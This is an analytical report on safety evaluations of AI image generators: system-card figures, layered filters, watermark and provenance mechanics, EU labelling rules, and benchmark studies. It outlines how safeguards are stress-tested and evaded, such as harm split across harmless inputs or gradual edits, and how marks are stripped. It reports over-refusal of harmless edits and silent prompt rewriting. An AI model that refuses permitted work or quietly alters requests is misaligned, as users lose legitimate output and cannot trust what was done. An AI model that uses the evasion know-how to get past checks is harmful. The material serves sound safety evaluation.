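The five-to-one ratio of extra refusals to prevented images is a poor guide to whether the refusals are worthwhile, because the harms differ so much. Preventing one fake nude of a real person easily justifies refusing five drawings of a sword fight, but preventing one drawing with slightly too much blood hardly does. A company that knew its ratio for each kind of picture could let the chat model refuse readily when the risk is a fake nude and leave excess blood to the output filter. OpenAI's categories are too broad to show how well this would work, since "violence,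 abuse and hate" includes both extremist propaganda and bullying.

OpenAI also reran old conversations through the finished safeguards, so the human testers could not adapt to those safeguards. A persistent person might therefore succeed more often than 29 times in 1,000.

### Images 2.0 and its two layers of checks

ChatGPT Images 2.0 can draw immediately in instant mode, or reason and search the web first in thinking mode. A language model trained to reason about safety policies checks all text and pictures that go into the generator, as well as the finished picture. Other classifiers check the request before it reaches the generator.

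For its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI wrote prompts designed to produce forbidden images and generated images from them. In thinking mode, it ran the prompts more than once because the first run produced very few forbidden images. An AI grader judged each image ten times, and OpenAI used the consensus. OpenAI then counted how many of the forbidden images each layer of checks would have stopped.

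| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke the policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Of these, caught by the image check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Missed, as a share of all pictures | 0.9% | 0.8% |

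Two checks help most when they make different mistakes. In instant mode the image check missed 12.7% of the forbidden pictures and the prompt check missed 22.8%. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss

0.127 × 0.228 = 0.029

or 2.9%, which is about 20 of the 685 pictures. They actually missed 27, so they have some blind spots in common, but not many. In thinking mode the same calculation predicts 56 misses, close to the actual 58. The prompt check is therefore worth having even though the image check catches more. In instant mode it caught 60 forbidden pictures that the image check had missed.

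Instant mode and thinking mode end up with almost the same rate of unsafe pictures. Thinking mode draws far fewer forbidden pictures before the checks, because OpenAI trained its model to turn a harmful request into a safe picture. But the checks miss a larger share of the ones it does draw, perhaps because more of them are borderline cases. If the checks failed altogether, instant mode would produce forbidden pictures for 22% of these prompts and thinking mode for 6.7%, so thinking mode is the safer design.

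Turning a harmful request into a safe one can also leave users unaware that their request was changed, as when ChatGPT rewrote prompts for DALL-E 3 without telling them. OpenAI does not mention in the card whether users are told when Images 2.0 draws something different from what they asked for.

### Images 2.5 and the limits of its test

For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI switched from classifiers to a language model for the initial screening of requests, and began analysing uploaded pictures together with the prompt. A filter that checks the words and the picture separately could miss that "Put him in handcuffs" is harmless when the upload is a cartoon burglar but not when it is a photograph of a politician.

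OpenAI tested the new safeguards on a set of challenging prompts and included Images 2.0 for comparison. The first two columns of figures show how often the user would have seen an unsafe picture. The last two show what happened to the rest of the prompts for Sunburst, the stronger of the two Images 2.5 models.

| Category | Unsafe shown, Images 2.0 | Unsafe shown, Sunburst | Blocked, Sunburst | Safe picture, Sunburst |
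| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 2.07% | 0.52% | 89.1% | 10.4% |
| Violence and gore | 1.93% | 0.64% | 16.3% | 83.1% |
| Political | 1.06% | 0.35% | 9.2% | 90.4% |
| Hate | 0.36% | 0.36% | 11.9% | 87.7% |
| Extremism | 2.56% | 0.00% | 15.4% | 84.6% |
| Self-harm | 1.51% | 1.13% | 22.3% | 76.6% |
| Abuse | 2.54% | 1.69% | 25.4% | 72.9% |
| Wrongdoing | 2.45% | 2.86% | 10.2% | 86.9% |
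| Other | 2.08% | 1.64% | 23.9% | 74.5% |
| All prompts | 1.64% | 1.09% | 21.9% | 77.0% |

Sunburst did better than Images 2.0 in seven of the nine categories, but none of these improvements is statistically significant. OpenAI does not publish the number of prompts in each category, but the percentages for sexual content are consistent with a set of 193 prompts, where four led to an unsafe picture from Images 2.0 and one led to an unsafe picture from Sunburst.

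OpenAI used McNemar's test, which looks only at prompts on which the two models had different results. In the case most favourable to Sunburst, its one failure was also a failure for Images 2.0, which leaves three prompts on which only Sunburst was safe. If the models were equally safe, all three would favour the same model with a probability of

2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25

so chance alone could easily explain the difference. Similarly, the percentages for extremism fit a set of only 39 prompts. Finding no unsafe pictures among 39 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%.

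Safety for sexual content depends heavily on the filters, which blocked a large share of the prompts in that category. On political prompts, the model usually drew something acceptable, so the filters were rarely needed. OpenAI counts fake or compromising pictures of real people under "other", together with religious satire and several unrelated problems, so the rate for these pictures is unknown.

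The rates also depend on the test. Images 2.0 had an unsafe rate of about 0.9% in its own system card, but the same generation of the product had a rate of 1.64% in the card for Images 2.5. OpenAI must have changed the prompts, the grading or the safeguards between the two tests. For the same reason, GPT-4o's 29 unsafe results per 1,000 cannot be compared with Sunburst's 11.

Neither of the two later cards reports wrongful refusals, so it is hard to know whether the safeguards have improved since GPT-4o.

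ChatGPT and the API together produce more than 3 billion pictures a week, according to an OpenAI figure cited by The Next Web. Even if only one in a million were unsafe, users would receive about 3,000 unsafe pictures a week.

### Dangerous instructions in pictures

OpenAI also examined the risk that a picture could contain dangerous instructions. For Images 2.0, it tried to generate infographics and other pictures that could help a beginner make biological toxins. A bioweapons expert checked the results and judged a few accurate enough to possibly help. OpenAI therefore applied the safeguards it uses for models with high biological capability, including a biological safety policy written for pictures. It tested its monitor on 772 relevant images and reported that the monitor performed about as well as the equivalent system for text, but published no rates.

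OpenAI tested Images 2.5 differently. It took questions from its language model evaluations, prompted the image model to draw a picture containing its reasoning and final answer, and graded only the answer. Neither model reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology or cybersecurity, but the company kept the biological safeguards as a precaution.

Keeping them was sensible, because the newer test measures the image model's knowledge, and the danger also depends on what the model can draw. A user could get the facts elsewhere and use the model only to turn them into a clear diagram. The expert review of Images 2.0 came closer to measuring that danger.

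### Google's account of its safeguards

Google's newest Gemini image model is Nano Banana 2.1, which Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists under 6 October 2026. Gangwar's *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text* (2026) reported that Google was still adding the model to its products in November. Google DeepMind's documents for three earlier models have nearly identical safety sections: *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025), which covers Nano Banana Pro; *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), which covers Nano Banana 2; and *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image* (2026).

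Google says that it filters the training data, trains the models further with human feedback and adds filters to the finished products. Specialist teams try to make the models break the rules, and evaluators from outside the development team run separate tests. The listed policies cover child abuse, hate, dangerous activities, harassment, explicit sexual content and medical misinformation. The list does not include deceptive pictures of real people, although Google does not present it as complete.

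None of the three documents gives an unsafe-output rate or an over-refusal rate, though they measure picture quality in great detail. Google compared Nano Banana 2 with rival models on nine kinds of drawing and editing task and published each rating with a margin of error. Customers can therefore see that Nano Banana 2 edits pictures better than the original Nano Banana, but they can't tell whether it is safer.

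Google also approached dangerous knowledge differently. It tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable model in the family, and found that it reached none of the company's critical thresholds, so Google DeepMind concluded that Nano Banana 2 was unlikely to reach them either. This is a reasonable argument about what the model knows, but it doesn't address whether a diagram could help someone more than a written answer would.

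OpenAI also chooses and grades its own tests. But it publishes the results, so outsiders can find weaknesses, such as the small samples behind the figures for Images 2.5. Google's documents contain nothing comparable for outsiders to examine.

### Signed metadata

OpenAI and Google both label their AI-generated images with signed metadata and a hidden watermark. The metadata follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. OpenAI began adding it to DALL-E 3's images in 2024. Camera makers and news organisations use the same standard to record where genuine photographs come from.

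In simplified form, the generator first computes a hash of the picture, a short number that changes if anyone alters the file's image data. It combines the hash with facts about the picture's origin and signs the result with a secret key:

h = H(picture)

m = (h, issuer, model, time)

s = Sign(m, secret key)

The file then contains the picture, the record m and the signature s. To check them, a program recomputes the hash and uses OpenAI's public key to test whether the signature fits the record. The hash no longer matches if someone has altered the picture, and the signature no longer fits if they have changed the issuer's name. Making a new signature in OpenAI's name requires its secret key.

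OpenAI's *Content provenance* includes a sample result for developers in which a "trusted" record lists the company, the model and the time of creation to the second.

A signature prevents forgery of the record, but the record is still easily lost because it is stored next to the image data rather than in the picture itself. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) explains that uploads, resizing, screenshots and changes of file format can all remove it. People do these things every day with no intent to deceive.

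### Hidden watermarks

A hidden watermark is part of the picture, so it can survive when the metadata is lost. OpenAI adopted SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark, in May 2026. According to *Nano Banana 2* (Raisinghani, 2026), Google uses SynthID in its own image models and combines it with C2PA metadata.

An older and simpler kind of watermark shows the principle. The program makes each pixel very slightly lighter or darker, following a secret random pattern:

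x′_i = x_i + a · w_i

Here x_i is the original value of pixel i, w_i is +1 or −1 according to the pattern, and a is the size of the change. A detector that knows the pattern multiplies each pixel's deviation from the average x̄ by the matching w_i, and takes the mean over all N pixels:

S = (1/N) · Σ w_i · (x′_i − x̄)

In an unmarked picture the positive and negative terms cancel, so S is close to 0. In a marked picture each pixel contributes a small amount in the same direction, so S is close to a.

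Suppose a is 1 on a scale from 0 to 255, which is too small to notice, and pixel values have a standard deviation of 50. For a picture of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, the random variation in S is 50/1,024, or about 0.05. A score of 1 is 20 times that, so the detector can be almost certain. If someone crops the picture to 1% of its area, the random variation grows to about 0.5, and a score of 1 is only twice that, which could happen by chance.

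SynthID uses two neural networks instead of a fixed pattern. One makes small changes to the picture, and the other detects them. Google DeepMind trained the two together so that the changes stay invisible but the detector can still find them after common edits.

OpenAI writes on its help page that the SynthID watermark in ChatGPT's pictures can withstand light edits, cropping and screenshots, but that heavy cropping or compression may make it undetectable. It gives no detection rates to support this. The only rates on the page are for a different watermark, which OpenAI adds to text. With the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts by mistake, it recognised 69.0% of marked texts in Spanish and 42.2% in Romanian before OpenAI strengthened the watermark in languages where detection was weaker.

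### What the marks can and cannot establish

Anyone can upload a picture to OpenAI's verification page, which checks for both marks. If it finds either one, an OpenAI tool probably processed the picture, but the result does not show how much the tool changed. For example, if a press photographer used ChatGPT to brighten a genuine photograph of a politician's arrest, the file could carry a mark, and the politician might then dismiss the photograph as fake.

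A negative result means much less. The marks may have been lost, or the picture may come from an older model or another company's generator. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google’s SynthID* points out that OpenAI's measures cover only its own products. Suppose a newspaper checks 1,000 fake pictures, of which OpenAI's tools made 300, and the marks survive in 80% of those. The page would identify 240 fakes and find nothing in the other 760, so readers who took a negative result as proof that a picture is genuine would be wrong about all 760.

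Both marks only describe a picture that already exists, so neither prevents anyone from making one. They help mainly when the harm comes from deception, and much less with a fake nude, which can humiliate the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake.

### The EU's labelling duty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act now requires companies that provide AI systems for generating pictures, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that it is artificial. The marks must be effective and robust as far as technically feasible. Systems that only help with standard editing, or that do not substantially alter what the user supplied, are exempt.

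The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, but an amendment to the Act extended the marking rule's deadline to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market.

A company or public body that uses these systems has a separate duty to disclose that AI made or altered any deepfake it publishes, although a discreet notice is enough for obvious satire and works of art. A hidden watermark does not meet this requirement, because viewers cannot see it. OpenAI warns its customers that its marks do not replace visible labels.

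OpenAI and several other large AI providers have also signed a code of practice on marking AI-generated content. To comply with the law, OpenAI has begun to watermark text that ChatGPT writes for users in the EU. It marks pictures worldwide, except those that developers make with gpt-image-1 or gpt-image-1.5, because it plans to withdraw those models soon.

The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules but not from Article 50. A company that offers an app based on Stable Diffusion in the EU must therefore mark its pictures, even though the published weights do not add a mark. The disclosure duty does not cover personal, non-professional uses of AI, such as making a fake picture for revenge.

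## Does combining reading and drawing weaken safety?

A model that can both read and draw might be safer than a plain image generator, because it could recognize a harmful request before drawing anything. But it might also be more dangerous, because it can understand harmful requests that a simpler generator would misread. Two large sets of tests from spring 2026 found that most unified models produce unsafe pictures at high rates. The cause is less clear, because developers of open unified models generally skip safety alignment, which could also explain the results.

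### UniSAFE: the same harm requested in different ways

*UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used seven tasks to test whether the form of a request affects a model's safety. Four produce a picture: drawing from text, editing a picture, combining two pictures, and editing a picture over several turns. The other three produce text in response to text, a picture, or both.

Each case began with the smallest element that makes a result unacceptable, such as a forged university diploma. An AI model expanded it into a full description of a harmful picture or a harmful text request, then adapted the description to every task with the same type of output. The 781 picture descriptions produced four cases each and the 1,226 text descriptions produced three each, for a total of 6,802. In all four picture tasks, the model being tested is asked for the same forged diploma, so if it draws the diploma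 in one task but not in another, the form of the request made the difference.

Three AI models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 nano and Qwen2.5-VL-72B) judged every output. The table shows the unsafe-output rates, averaged across the three judges, for five of the models tested. A dash marks a task that the model's official software does not support.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 | Janus-Pro-7B | BAGEL | OmniGen2 |
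| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drawing from text | 26.4% | 44.0% | 64.1% | 66.8% | 55.8% |
| Editing a picture | 29.0% | 51.6% | – | 55.0% | 44.9% |
| Combining two pictures | 34.8% | 43.5% | – | – | 26.1% |
| Editing over several turns | 31.3% | 53.9% | – | 60.2% | 17.4% |
| Text in, text out | 6.2% | 36.4% | 50.3% | 54.5% | 44.3% |
| Picture in, text out | 5.5% | 26.5% | 22.6% | 46.1% | 32.8% |
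| Picture and text in, text out | 12.7% | 36.0% | 36.3% | 42.0% | 34.6% |

GPT-5 did better than Gemini 2.5 on every task, mostly because it refused more often. UniSAFE contains no harmless requests, so it can't measure how often either system would refuse them. The test may also be slightly unfair to Gemini. Lee and colleagues made the input pictures with Gemini's image generator and dropped the cases it refused, so the set lacks some cases that Gemini would have blocked.

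### Why pictures fail more often than text

GPT-5's rates average 30% on the four picture tasks and 8% on the three text tasks. Gemini 2.5, Janus-Pro and BAGEL also did worse on the picture tasks, while OmniGen2 did about equally badly on both.

Part of this gap may come from the test, because its picture and text cases cover different harms. For example, only the picture cases cover copyright, and only the text cases cover hacking. Gemini's results also come from two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro for text and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image for pictures.

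The refusals suggest a more important reason. Lee and colleagues distinguished between refusals by the model, which writes that it can't help, and refusals by the system around it, which returns an error or nothing. On text tasks, most of GPT-5's refusals came from the model. On picture tasks, every refusal by GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 came from the surrounding system. That system may include a capable AI model, such as OpenAI's reasoning monitor, but the safety training that teaches a chatbot to decline in words did not visibly protect the pictures. The open models had no such system and refused nothing in this test.

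Combining pictures and editing over several turns are hard to police because every input can be harmless. A portrait of a politician and a photograph of a police car are both harmless, but combining them can produce a fake picture of the politician's arrest. A filter that checks each input separately would miss this. In a conversation, the harm can also build gradually through edits that are each too small to matter. A safeguard has to predict the result from all the inputs together or examine the finished picture. Examining the picture works well for visible harms such as gore, but it can't show whether a pictured arrest happened.

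Open models had lower average rates of unsafe output than the commercial ones on these two tasks. When combining pictures, they produced unsafe results 27.6% of the time, against 39.2% for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. Lee and colleagues suspect that the open models often failed to understand the instruction and drew something harmless by accident. OmniGen2's unsafe rate fell from 55.8% on plain drawing to 17.4% on editing over several turns, which fits this explanation. If so, the open models will lose this advantage as they improve.

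Lee and colleagues also argue that more capable models are generally riskier. For images, they report what they call a strong correlation (r = 0.53) between a model's GenEval score and its unsafe-output rate. This correlation is based on only four models (Show-o, Janus-Pro, BAGEL and UniWorld-V1), and with so few, two unrelated quantities would show a correlation at least this strong about 47% of the time. The result also depends on which tasks are included. The reported figure is consistent with the unsafe-output rates for generating images from text. However, the image rates printed beside the GenEval scores include other image tasks for two of the models, and using those rates gives a correlation of −0.28.

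### Uni-SafeBench: two judgements of every output

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Unification Come at a Cost?*, introduced a second test, Uni-SafeBench, with 2,939 harmful requests across seven tasks. Four tasks consist of questions about pictures, where the harm lies in the picture, the question, both, or only their combination. The other three consist of requests for harmful text, a harmful drawing or a harmful edit.

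An AI judge assesses each output twice, once in light of what the user was trying to achieve (the contextual judgement) and once on its own (the intrinsic judgement). Advice to disconnect a red wire is harmless by itself but dangerous if the request concerned high-voltage equipment. A graphic description of wounds may be unsafe even if the user asked an innocent question about a rescue scene. An output counts as safe only if it passes both judgements.

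On the 390 requests for harmful drawings, 19.7% of Janus-Pro's pictures failed the contextual judgement, 24.9% failed the intrinsic one, and 33.8% failed at least one. The share that failed both was therefore

19.7% + 24.9% − 33.8% = 10.8%

so either judgement alone would have missed many of the pictures that the other caught.

None of the open unified models explicitly refused any of these drawing requests. This result is less informative than it looks, because the judge's instructions for pictures allowed only the verdicts "safe" and "unsafe", not a refusal. The result still holds for Janus-Pro, since DeepSeek's standard program makes it output a picture whatever the prompt. Peng and colleagues also attribute the lack of refusals to the structure of open models, in which a separate drawing process leaves little room to refuse.

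Uni-SafeBench gives stronger evidence than UniSAFE for a link between ability and risk. Of six open models (Emu3, Harmon, Janus-Pro, JanusFlow, Show-o2 and Tar-1.5B), JanusFlow was the worst at following complex drawing prompts and had the highest share of safe pictures, 76.2%. Show-o2 was the best at following them and had the lowest share, 65.9%. The correlation between drawing ability and safety across the six models is −0.90. Six models is a small sample, and they differ in many other ways, but chance alone would produce a correlation this strong less than 2% of the time.

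The overall scores are harder to use because they cover different tasks. GPT-4o was safe in 94.6% of cases, but this figure covers only tasks with text output because the researchers did not have access to its image generation. Chameleon's 99.3% has the same limit, and the model refused so often that it was of little use for ordinary questions. Among models tested on all seven tasks, Gemini 2.5 was safe in 87.2% of cases, Tar-7B in 67.9% and BAGEL in 53.1%.

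Even these scores are uncertain by several points. *FlexUMM* (2026), which lets a unified model vary how much computation it uses, reran Uni-SafeBench on BAGEL and got 44.0% instead of the earlier 53.1%. Its modification raised the score to 44.9%, a gain about a tenth as large as the gap between the two measurements of unmodified BAGEL.

### The safety cost of unification

Peng and colleagues conclude that combining reading and drawing can make a model less safe. Their best evidence comes from the 630 text-only harmful requests, which a unified model should handle about as well as its backbone does.

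| Model | Can draw | Backbone | Safe answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | No | – | 98.1% |
| Show-o2 | Yes | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 89.4% |
| Tar-7B | Yes | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 66.0% |
| BAGEL | Yes | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 51.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL-Chat | No | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek-VL-Base | No | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base | 64.8% |
| Janus-Pro-7B | Yes | DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Base | 63.5% |

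BAGEL and Tar-7B were built from Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with safety alignment, and lost much of that alignment. Peng and colleagues measured the probability each model gave to words that typically begin a refusal. For the first word of the answer, this probability averaged 94% in Qwen2.5-7B, 17% in Tar-7B and about 0.002% in BAGEL. The measure misses some safe behavior, since BAGEL still answered about half the requests safely, but it shows that BAGEL had almost entirely lost the original model's tendency to refuse from the first word.

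The researchers suggest that a refusal needs a narrow set of first words, while generating varied text and pictures favours a wider one. Ordinary forgetting would also explain the result, because further training on almost anything can weaken a language model's refusals, and combining reading and drawing takes a great deal of it. Show-o2, built from the same backbone, lost only 9 percentage points, so a large loss is not inevitable.

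Janus-Pro is a different case because its backbone had no safety alignment to lose. DeepSeek-VL-Base and DeepSeek-VL-Chat can both read pictures but not draw them, and DeepSeek-VL-Base is the fairer comparison because it also lacks alignment. The gap between it and Janus-Pro is 1.3 points, about half a standard error, so the ability to draw made no detectable difference on these requests. Peng and colleagues find a gap of 34 points when they compare Janus-Pro with DeepSeek-VL-Chat, but that model received safety alignment.

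Counting all five tasks with text output changes the result a little. DeepSeek-VL-Chat was safe in 84.5% of cases, DeepSeek-VL-Base in 61.6% and Janus-Pro in 56.0%. Lack of alignment can therefore account for about 23 of the 28 points between Janus-Pro and DeepSeek-VL-Chat. Much of the rest comes from harmful questions about harmless pictures, where Janus-Pro was safe 46.0% of the time and DeepSeek-VL-Base 61.0%. That difference is more than four standard errors, too large to be chance. Learning to draw may have made Janus-Pro less safe, but the two models also learned to read from different data.

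UniSAFE reports a much smaller drop in safety. On its text requests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which reads pictures but can't draw, gave unsafe answers 48.7% of the time, and BAGEL did so 54.5% of the time. In Uni-SafeBench the same two models were 47 points apart. Uni-SafeBench's requests mostly state their harmful purpose openly, and safety alignment teaches models to recognise such requests. UniSAFE's requests look more innocent. The Qwen models' alignment apparently gave little protection against those, so BAGEL had little protection to lose.

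BLIP3-o, another model in UniSAFE, suggests a way to avoid the loss. It keeps Qwen2.5-VL-7B frozen and trains a separate generator to draw. Its rate of unsafe text was 47.7%, almost the same as Qwen2.5-VL's, but it drew unsafe pictures for 61.6% of the requests. Freezing the language half preserves its behaviour in text, safe or unsafe, but does not make the pictures safer.

Combining reading and drawing seems to have weakened safety in some of these models as developers built them, but it has not been shown to do so in general. To test this, a developer could give two copies of one backbone the same amount of further training, teach only one of them to draw, and then give both the same safety alignment.

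### Understanding harmful prompts

The text results don't settle whether unified models draw more unsafe pictures than plain image generators. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared five unified models, including Janus-Pro and BAGEL, with two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5. They gave each model 1,184 prompts, generated ten pictures per prompt without external safeguards, and had OpenAI's moderation tool judge all 82,880 pictures.

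Both versions of Stable Diffusion had lower unsafe-output rates than the unified models on all five sets of prompts. On 30 long, detailed prompts, for example, the rate was 28.0% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 61.3% for Janus-Pro. Ying and colleagues had found a gap of only 4 percentage points between these two models on their I2P prompts.

Much of Stable Diffusion's apparent safety came from its failure to produce coherent pictures. Many of its pictures were damaged, with illegible text or meaningless patches, and the judge rated nearly all of these as safe. Leng and colleagues tested the models on 50 prompts from the internet forum 4chan, chosen for their complicated language. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures 80.0% of the time, BAGEL 4.5% of the time and Janus-Pro never. When the researchers replaced the offensive words with harmless ones, Stable Diffusion's damage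 rate was still 75.5%, so the model wasn't reacting to the offensive content.

A fairer measure would leave out the damaged pictures. If u is the share of all pictures that are unsafe and d is the share that are damaged, then the unsafe share of the intact pictures is

u / (1 − d)

provided that no damaged picture counts as unsafe. Suppose a generator damages 80% of its pictures and 12% of the total are unsafe. Among the intact ones, the share is 0.12 / 0.20 = 60%. A model that damages nothing and has an unsafe-output rate of 45% would look far worse, although it is less likely to draw something harmful when it understands the prompt. Leng and colleagues measured damage only on the forum prompts, which are unlike normal requests to an image generator, so their study doesn't show how much of the gap on other prompts has this cause.

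Language has a similar effect. When the researchers translated the 30 long prompts into Chinese, both versions of Stable Diffusion had a rate of 0% because they could not interpret the Chinese text. Janus-Pro's rate was still 19.7%.

Better understanding makes a model riskier in practice, because a user who asks for something harmful is more likely to get it. But the risk doesn't depend on combining both abilities in one model. Qwen-Image draws with a separate diffusion transformer guided by a language model, and it had the highest rate for drawing from text in UniSAFE, 73.1%. Any generator that gets better at following prompts will have the same problem unless its safeguards also improve.

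Leng and colleagues also found that software for detecting fake pictures worked less well on unified models. One detector recognised at least 81% of Stable Diffusion's pictures as artificial but only 48% of those from the original Janus. Most of this gap came from the detectors' training data. A detector trained on pictures from all seven models recognised over 90% of each model's pictures. However, it became less reliable when unified models received more detailed prompts, while its accuracy on Stable Diffusion barely changed.

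### Three rates for one model

The three studies give Janus-Pro-7B very different unsafe-output rates for drawing from text.

| Study | Rate | Prompts | Judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues | 64.1% | Detailed descriptions of harmful scenes | Average of three AI models |
| Peng and colleagues | 33.8% | 390 prompts adapted from an older safety test | One AI model, two judgements |
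| Leng and colleagues | 61.3% | 30 long prompts, ten pictures each | OpenAI's moderation tool |

The choice of judge alone could explain a difference of this size. In UniSAFE, Gemini 2.5 Pro rated 49.0% of Janus-Pro's pictures unsafe, while Qwen2.5-VL-72B rated 64.7% of the same pictures unsafe and GPT-5 nano 78.7%. Lee and colleagues stress that their judges agree closely, with correlations above 0.96 between the judges' average risk ratings. But these correlations show only that the judges rank models and tasks in much the same order, and judges can do that while rating very different shares of pictures unsafe.

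The definitions of harm also differ. UniSAFE counts forged documents and copied characters as harmful, while the other two focus more on sexual, violent and hateful content. The prompts matter at least as much. The 30 prompts behind the 61.3% all come from the set that produced the largest gap between Janus-Pro and Stable Diffusion, and the rate fell below 20% when the same prompts were in Chinese. Ying and colleagues' figure of 43.7% came from a different mixture of prompts.

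None of these numbers is the true rate for Janus-Pro, because the rate depends on what people ask for.

### Can a unified model check its own drawings?

A unified model can look at a picture it has just drawn, so in principle it could serve as its own output filter. Lee and colleagues measured this ability with a self-awareness score. The model judges whether each of its outputs is unsafe, and the score is the share of cases in which it agrees with an external judge:

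score = (1/N) · Σ [R_j = S_j]

Here N is the number of outputs, R_j is the external judge's verdict on output j, S_j is the model's own verdict, and the bracket is 1 if the two verdicts agree and 0 otherwise.

Most models scored around 60%, but a model can score that high without recognising anything. Suppose a model draws 100 pictures, of which the judge rates 64 unsafe. If the model labels every picture unsafe, it agrees with the judge 64 times and scores 64%. A second model might correctly flag 40 of the 64 unsafe pictures and wrongly flag 10 of the 36 safe ones. It agrees with the judge in 40 + 26 = 66 cases and scores 66%. Only the second model would be usable as a filter, even though the scores are almost the same.

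GPT-5 had the safest outputs and a low self-awareness score, which Lee and colleagues interpret as a trade-off between safety and self-awareness. The score can't support that conclusion, because it depends on how many unsafe outputs a model produces as well as how well it recognises them. Reporting the share of unsafe pictures caught and the share of safe pictures wrongly flagged would measure recognition separately.

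A model could also check a request before drawing by working out in words what the picture would show. In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) found that unified models often can't describe what they can draw. They asked ChatGPT-5 to reproduce nine famous film posters from memory and, separately, to describe them. The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements for an accurate copy, and the descriptions failed 45%. Most errors in the descriptions were invented or wrong details, such as characters who aren't on the poster.

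To rule out explanations specific to ChatGPT, Aerni and colleagues trained two open models, Janus-Pro and Harmon, to draw 600 invented people by name. The models learned to draw each person's eye colour, hair colour, hairstyle and accessories accurately, but did barely better than guessing on multiple-choice questions about the same features. The researchers had trained only the language backbone, which also writes the answers, so the knowledge was stored there, but the models could use it only for drawing.

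This weakens the case for safety training that uses only text. In a further experiment, Aerni and colleagues showed that a model with such training could refuse requests that used an unsafe concept's usual name and still be able to draw the concept. The problem affects checks before drawing much more than checks afterwards, because the model can examine a finished picture like any other and does not have to recall what the concept looks like.

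### Defences and their costs

The simplest way to use a model's understanding for safety is to let it plan in words before it draws. *Unsafe by Reciprocity* (2026) found that such planning consistently reduced unsafe pictures, partly because the plans described the scene in more neutral terms, but that deliberate attacks easily defeated this protection. Planning can also change a request without the user knowing, as can ChatGPT's rewriting of prompts for DALL-E 3.

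Safety training changes the model itself. *EAR* (2025) introduced a fine-tuning method for erasing concepts from autoregressive generators and describes itself as the first systematic study of the subject. Methods designed for diffusion models don't transfer well because an autoregressive model predicts one patch at each step, and that patch may contain too little of the picture for a correction to work (*VCE*, 2025).

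A more direct approach is to train the model to draw a harmless picture when the prompt is harmful. *Obliviate* tested a version of this on Janus-Pro and other models by inserting a harmful concept into 1,000 ordinary prompts and training the model to draw what it would have drawn without the insertion. *VCE* warns that simple fine-tuning of this kind can substantially damage pictures of safe concepts. For a model that can't refuse in words, this damage is equivalent to over-refusal, because users don't get the harmless pictures they asked for.

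Over-refusal, in the ordinary sense, is when a model that answers in text refuses harmless questions because they resemble harmful ones. *Safe in Its Own Words* (2026) aims to reduce harmful answers without causing this problem in models that reason about pictures, by using guidance from the model itself in safety training. The method covers only text answers, so it would have to be adapted before it could safeguard image generation.

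A third option is a separate guard model. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains one in two stages, first to describe an unsafe picture in detail and then to identify the violation and reject it. For editing, the guard needs to consider the picture and the instruction together. In a test on 766 unsafe edits, *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (2026) found that a guard that interpreted both rejected 65.0%, while one that used only the text it could extract rejected 4.1%. The comparison doesn't show how many harmless edits the better guard would reject.

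Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, measured both kinds of error in live image-editing services. They paired each of 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures with nine editing instructions. Three instructions were neutral (such as improving the quality), three reduced the risk (such as blurring sensitive parts), and three asked for something harmful. The table shows how often Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's gpt-image-1-mini and Alibaba's hosted Qwen editor blocked the requests.

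| Picture | Instruction | Gemini | GPT | Qwen service |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Neutral | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Safe | Risk-reducing | 11.2% | 7.2% | 1.5% |
| Unsafe | Neutral | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% |
| Unsafe | Risk-reducing | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% |
| Safe | Harmful | 86.9% | 81.5% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe | Harmful | 87.3% | 81.7% | 12.3% |

Gemini and GPT responded mainly to the words. Gemini blocked 87.1% of harmful instructions and GPT blocked 81.6%, and whether the picture was safe made almost no difference to these rates. But how harmful the words were did not reliably predict a refusal. GPT refused one harmful instruction every time and allowed another in a third of cases, although a moderation tool had rated the two as equally risky.

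Gemini and GPT blocked fewer than a quarter of the edits to unsafe pictures when the instruction was neutral. Yang and colleagues count a higher blocking rate as better but admit this is debatable. Improving the quality of a sexual picture made without consent is harmful, but a newspaper has good reasons to brighten a war photograph.

Over-refusal, which the study defines as blocking a neutral edit to a safe picture or a risk-reducing edit to any picture, was 14.0% for Gemini and 11.5% for GPT. Gemini's rate was only 3.6% on ordinary photographs unrelated to any risk. But both services blocked about a fifth of requests to blur or hide something in an unsafe picture, such as gore, nearly as often as they blocked neutral edits to the same pictures, such as sharpening.

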